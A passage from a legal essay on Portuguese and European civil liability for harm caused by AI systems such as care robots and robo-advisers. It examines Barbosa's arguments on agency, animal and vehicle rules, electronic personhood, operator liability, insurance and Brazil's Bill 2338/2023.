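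Victims can now also claim for medically recognised psychological harm and for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The €500 threshold is gone, as the law firm Morais Leitão pointed out in *New rules on product liability* (2024). Victims still cannot claim for the defective product itself. Nor can they claim for a product damaged by one of its own defective components, if that component was installed or connected by the product's manufacturer or within its control. The directive excludes other property only if the victim used it exclusively for professional purposes, so the neighbour could now recover the cost of a laptop that she used mainly for work but sometimes for watching films. Companies still cannot claim. Nor can the robo-adviser's client, because the directive covers financial losses only if they result from injury or from damage to property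 or data.

Barbosa does not assess the final directive in detail in these writings. The 2024 edition of her book has a section of about 16 pages on producer liability, but it appeared before the EU adopted the directive. Her late 2024 article, which the journal accepted three days before the adoption, mentions the reform only in passing. In it, she complains that the European model has no strict liability rule, and gives the example of an algorithm that corrupts its own data and so causes harm.

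Producer liability is strict, so her complaint is too broad if taken literally. The directive may even cover her example, since a product that corrupts its own data may well be less safe than people are entitled to expect. Her point holds for harm not caused by a defect. Portugal cannot solve that problem by making producers' liability for defects stricter than the directive allows, because article 3 generally prohibits member states from departing from the directive. But Portugal can impose liability on grounds other than a defect.

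## Agents, animals and the case for a new strict liability

The owner of the care robot might fall under one of three strict-liability rules in the *Código Civil*, which cover people who entrust tasks to others, use animals or control vehicles. Each rule applies to someone who, like the owner, benefits from a person, animal or machine that can harm others. If a court applied one of these rules to the robot, the owner could not escape liability by proving he had been careful.

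### The robot as an agent

Article 500 makes a principal liable for damage caused by his agent, even if he chose and supervised the agent carefully. Suppose the elderly man had employed a human carer, and she had swung round with a tray and broken the neighbour's wrist. He entrusted her with a task and could give her instructions, so he is a principal and she is his agent. She was also doing her job when she caused the damage, as the article requires, and he would be liable even if she had disobeyed him. Finally, the carer must herself be bound to compensate the victim, which normally means she was at fault. If she should have looked before turning, the neighbour can claim from the elderly man, who can then recover the money from the carer.

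The robot was also doing its job when it hit the neighbour. But Barbosa thinks the claim fails because a robot isn't a person who can be entrusted with a task, and harm can't be attributed to its conduct as it can to an agent's. Article 500 could apply only if lawmakers made the robot a person. Even then, the neighbour would generally have to prove that the robot was at fault, and Barbosa regards fault as an ethical judgement that makes no sense for a machine.

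Article 500 still applies to the people behind the robot. It makes a software company liable for harm caused by a careless programmer it employs, for example, but in the neighbour's case no programmer was careless.

### Machines that perform contracts

Article 800 contains a similar rule for contracts. A party who uses other people to perform a contract is liable for their acts as if they were his own, so a bank is liable for bad advice from its employees. Barbosa argues that the article does not cover a robo-adviser, because this rule too applies only when the helper is a person. She sees the robo-adviser only as the bank's instrument.

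António Pinto Monteiro, another Coimbra law professor, largely agrees in his chapter of *Direito e Robótica* (2020), a volume of papers from a 2017 conference. He writes that courts could apply article 800 to robots only by a "very generous" analogy. Fault would also be a problem, since a party is normally not liable for a helper who did nothing blameworthy.

Pinto Monteiro's analysis also suggests that the analogy could hurt the client. Article 800 lets the parties exclude liability for helpers in advance. On his reading, the exclusion can cover even gross negligence or intentional harm by an independent helper, within the limits of public policy. If courts treated a bank's robo-adviser as an independent helper, the bank could try to use such a clause. As long as the robo-adviser counts as an instrument, the bank can exclude liability only for its own slight negligence.

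In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed a way round these obstacles. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, recommends that anyone who uses a machine in place of a human helper be liable for it to the same extent as for the helper. Courts would compare the machine's performance with what people expect of a human helper, without asking whether the machine was to blame. Once machines outperform humans, courts would instead compare the machine with similar technology available to the user.

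This proposal would help both the neighbour and the robo-adviser's client. The elderly man would be liable for the robot as he would be for a carer, and the bank would be liable for a recommendation that no competent human adviser would have made. Fairness is a strong argument for the proposal, because a business could otherwise reduce its liability by replacing staff with machines. But a Portuguese court could hardly adopt it for the neighbour's claim without new legislation, since article 483(2) limits liability without fault to cases specified by law.

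### Electronic personality

Another way to satisfy articles 500 and 800 would be to make robots legal persons. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this as a long-term option. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Barbosa opposes the idea in her 2020 article and at greater length in her chapter of *Direito e Robótica*.

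Supporters of legal personhood for robots point out that robots can learn, adapt and decide, and that some are more intelligent than small children or people in a coma. Barbosa replies that the law treats human beings as persons because it recognises an ethical status they all have, whatever their intelligence. This is why someone in a coma remains a person. She thinks a robot lacks this status because its autonomy is merely technological. It can choose between options, but cannot act ethically or care about others. She cites the neuroscientist António Damásio for the claim that robots will never have feelings, and adds that they will never have a soul either.

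Supporters of legal personality for robots also argue that companies are legal persons without being human. Barbosa accepts that the law created corporate personality, but says it did so to help people pursue shared interests. She thinks a robot's personality would serve no human interest, unless the aim is to let people escape responsibility. The robot would also have no assets, so someone behind it would have to pay anyway.

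The argument about human interests and assets would still hold if machines became more capable, but the claims about what machines lack are less certain. In *Responsabilidade por danos e Inteligência Artificial (IA)*, González (2020) stressed that deep-learning machines resemble people in several aspects of rationality. He asked whether people don't also learn largely by repeating actions and observing the effects.

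Barbosa concedes that her initial answer fits only the technology of her time. She then considers machines that might think and feel, and still refuses them personality. She argues that a computer cannot act ethically because its choices follow criteria that a person programmed. This is hard to reconcile with her argument about liability, which concerns machines that do things nobody programmed. She also appeals to the soul, which avoids this difficulty but will not persuade people who do not share her religious beliefs.

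By contrast, a robot without money cannot compensate the neighbour, however intelligent it is. Lawmakers could require the robot to have funds or insurance, but the money would come from its manufacturer or owner, and it would be simpler to make them liable directly. Limiting the neighbour's claim to the robot's funds would also make her bear part of the owner's risk, although she never chose to deal with the robot. That is a reason not to limit her claim, even if limited liability serves a human interest by encouraging people to invest in companies.

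The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has proposed a compromise based on Roman law. Roman slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give a slave a fund called a *peculium*, and victims could sue the master up to its value. Pagallo suggests that a robot's user could likewise set aside a "digital peculium". Barbosa is not greatly troubled by the limit on compensation, because strict liability usually has one, but she objects that the fund doesn't solve the problem of fault. If the legislature made the user pay whenever the robot's own risk caused harm, that would be strict liability, and the Roman category would be unnecessary.

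### Animals and vehicles

The rules on animals look more promising, because animals are not persons either. Under article 502, a person who uses an animal in his own interest is liable for the damage it causes if that damage results from the special danger of using it, even if he proves that he took care. If the elderly man had owned a large dog that jumped up and knocked the neighbour over, she could have claimed from him under this article. Like the dog, the robot behaves independently and serves its owner's interest.

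People know roughly how dogs and horses behave, whereas a learning robot may develop a danger that nobody has seen before. If anything, this strengthens the case for liability. But unlike an animal, a robot has a manufacturer and a software developer who can often make it safer by changing its design or updating it, so a rule that makes only the user liable may target the wrong person.

The main obstacle is legal, because article 11 allows courts to interpret exceptional rules broadly but not to extend them by analogy. Even a broad interpretation of "animal" cannot include a machine, so the neighbour needs an analogy. She could argue that article 502 isn't exceptional, because it expresses a general principle that whoever benefits from a danger should pay for the harm it causes. That argument might avoid article 11's bar on analogy, but it would not satisfy article 483(2), because a general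 principle is not a case specified by law.

Barbosa's chapter in *Direito e Robótica* suggests that she would reach the same result. She writes there that no rule imposes liability without fault for machines other than automated vehicles. That statement would be false if article 502 covered robots, although it is not about animals.

The presumption of fault in article 493(1) also covers people who have taken on the job of watching over animals. An analogy with this clause would not help the neighbour, because the same paragraph already applies to the robot as a thing.

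Driverless cars are easier to deal with, because article 503 expressly covers land vehicles. It imposes strict liability for damage resulting from the vehicle's own risks on whoever has effective control of the vehicle and uses it in his own interest. Barbosa asks whether the owner or the user has effective control when the car acts without human direction. Matos (2021), in *Sociedade de informação, responsabilidade civil e seguros*, asks whether article 503 will remain workable, since accidents will come mainly from failures of the machine. It may be better to rely on producer liability, or to hold the operators of traffic and communications systems liable.

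These doubts seem manageable. Portuguese lawyers generally understand effective control as practical power over the vehicle, which does not require anyone to steer it. An owner who sends his driverless car to collect a passenger still has that power. But a care robot that moves around a flat is not a land vehicle in any ordinary sense.

### The rules Barbosa would add

Barbosa ends her 2020 article by proposing legislation that would keep liability for fault but extend producer liability to purely economic losses and to failures to manage necessary updates after the sale. The EU's new product liability directive has since addressed much of the problem of updates, but it does not cover purely economic losses.

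Her main proposal is strict liability for the person who benefits from a robot, limited to harm that results from the robot's special danger. She favours the expert group's concept of the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from its use. The operator may be the owner or user, or a company that continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. If the care robot's software developer did this, it would be an operator as well as a producer, and could be liable even without a defect.

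Barbosa would apply this liability to a robot in everyday use only if the robot creates a special danger. Strict liability may also be inappropriate for systems that everyone uses, such as an algorithm that maps roads for driverless vehicles. She bases strict liability on distributive justice, so it is harder to justify making one person bear a risk from which everyone benefits. She adds that operator liability may not suit AI systems in private environments.

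This last limit could defeat the neighbour's claim, because the robot hit her in a private flat. The limit is reasonable for an elderly man who owns one robot, but less so for a company that supports thousands of them and can change how they all move.

Barbosa thinks robo-advisers are suitable for strict liability because they operate outside private environments and can typically cause significant harm. She takes these criteria from the expert group, which was thinking mainly of vehicles, drones and other machines that move in public spaces. The criteria therefore only weakly support strict liability for bad investment advice.

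Barbosa's proposal on contracts would serve the client better. It would make a party who uses AI to perform a contract liable, without fault, for the damage the AI causes. The bank would have to compensate the client for an unsuitable recommendation even if it had tested and supervised the robo-adviser properly. Barbosa would treat this as liability for the bank's own act, so she does not need to treat the machine as a human helper.

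### Operators, insurance and compensation funds

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution proposing an EU regulation with a similar form of operator liability. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable for death, injury, damage to property, and serious non-material harm that caused economic loss. They could not have defended themselves by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, would have excused them.

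For other systems, the court would have presumed the operator's fault. He could have rebutted this by showing, for example, that he had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it updated. The operator would also have had to pay for harm done by a hacker whom nobody could identify or who had no money.

The neighbour's claim would therefore have depended on whether the regulation's annex listed care robots as high-risk. If it did, the owner would have been liable however careful he had been. Otherwise, he could have relied on his update log and his supervision of the robot, as he can now.

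Looking back in 2024, Barbosa praised the Parliament for abandoning the idea of making the machine itself liable. She also welcomed the combination of compulsory insurance with rules that assign each risk to somebody. Her main criticisms were that the drafting was imprecise about unlawfulness and barely addressed causation.

Insurance may leave some victims without compensation, for instance if the owner never bought a policy or nobody can identify the person responsible. A draft report for the Parliament in May 2016 therefore suggested adding a guarantee fund for these cases. The 2017 resolution recommended not limiting the fund to uninsured damage. Barbosa objects to this extension. She accepts a fund that covers gaps in insurance, but thinks that a fund that pays in other cases removes the element of responsibility, and with it the legal character of the solution. Pinto Monteiro asks who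 would finance such a fund.

Matos also supports compulsory insurance, and thinks a guarantee fund is worth examining for accidents where nobody can tell which part of an AI system caused the harm. He would add a compulsory register of robots so that the insurance works in practice. The neighbour could then find out who insured the robot even if the owner refused to tell her.

### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

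Barbosa found a model for strict liability in article 27 of Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, as it stood when she wrote her late 2024 paper. It would make suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems liable without fault. For other systems, the court would presume fault. In both cases the victim would be entitled to full compensation, however autonomous the system was. Suppliers and operators could still avoid liability by proving that the harm was caused solely by the victim, a third party or an external chance event.

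Barbosa praises the strict liability but criticises the rule that suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be liable only to the extent of their participation in the damage. She objects that they may not have participated in any causal sense, and that it may be impossible to tell how much each contributed. In the care robot case, the neighbour would have to divide responsibility for a single movement between the companies that supplied the hardware, the software and perhaps the data. Barbosa prefers joint liability, which would spare the neighbour this task.

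The Brazilian Senate approved a different text on 10 December 2024, which dropped the general strict liability that Barbosa praised. It leaves liability mainly to existing civil and consumer law, and requires courts to consider the AI system's autonomy and level of risk when deciding which rules apply. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee began examining it in 2025.

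### Fault, cost and the case against a new rule

Barbosa's support for strict liability is in tension with her general theory of law. She thinks liability for fault has greater moral value, because law rests on human dignity, and dignity includes freedom and responsibility for how one uses that freedom. Strict liability involves no judgement of blame, so in her view it cannot serve all the purposes of civil liability. But she accepts it for activities whose features justify it, and she believes AI is one of them. AI systems can seriously harm people's most important interests, often without any fault that a victim could prove.

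She reduces the tension by tying strict liability to risk. An operator would be liable only if the harm resulted from the kind of danger that led the legislature to create the rule, not merely because his machine played some part in an accident. If the neighbour had tripped over the robot while it was switched off, for example, her injury would have had nothing to do with its ability to learn.

Barbosa also acknowledges that strict liability may not compensate victims in full, because it is usually capped. Under article 508, compensation for a road accident without fault cannot exceed the minimum cover required for compulsory motor insurance. The Parliament's 2020 proposal would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm. A broken wrist would cost far less, but a cap could matter if one faulty decision injured many people or wiped out many clients'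 savings. Article 502 has no cap, so the legislature can choose whether to cap a new strict liability.

Cost is a more serious objection. Operators would have to insure against accidents they could not have prevented, and insurers may charge high premiums for new machines with little accident history. Some owners might then not use a helpful robot. However, the accidents cost money under the present law too, and when nobody is at fault the victim bears the loss alone, as the neighbour does with two months' lost wages. An insurer can spread that loss over many owners. Barbosa does not estimate what her proposals would cost, so her case rests on fairness.

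Those who think existing law is sufficient can point out that judges may apply the presumption for dangerous activities strictly, and that the new product liability directive makes defects easier to prove. These points weaken the case for a general rule covering all AI. They are less convincing when applied to the robo-adviser's client, who would still get nothing from the bank if it had been careful.

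The European Commission gave a different reason for preferring fault-based liability when it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. It noted that AI products that could endanger the life, health or property of the general public, which were the most likely to justify strict liability, were not yet widely available. This was a reason to delay strict liability, and it weakens as such products spread. Barbosa observed that member states could have introduced their own strict liability rules even under the proposed directive.
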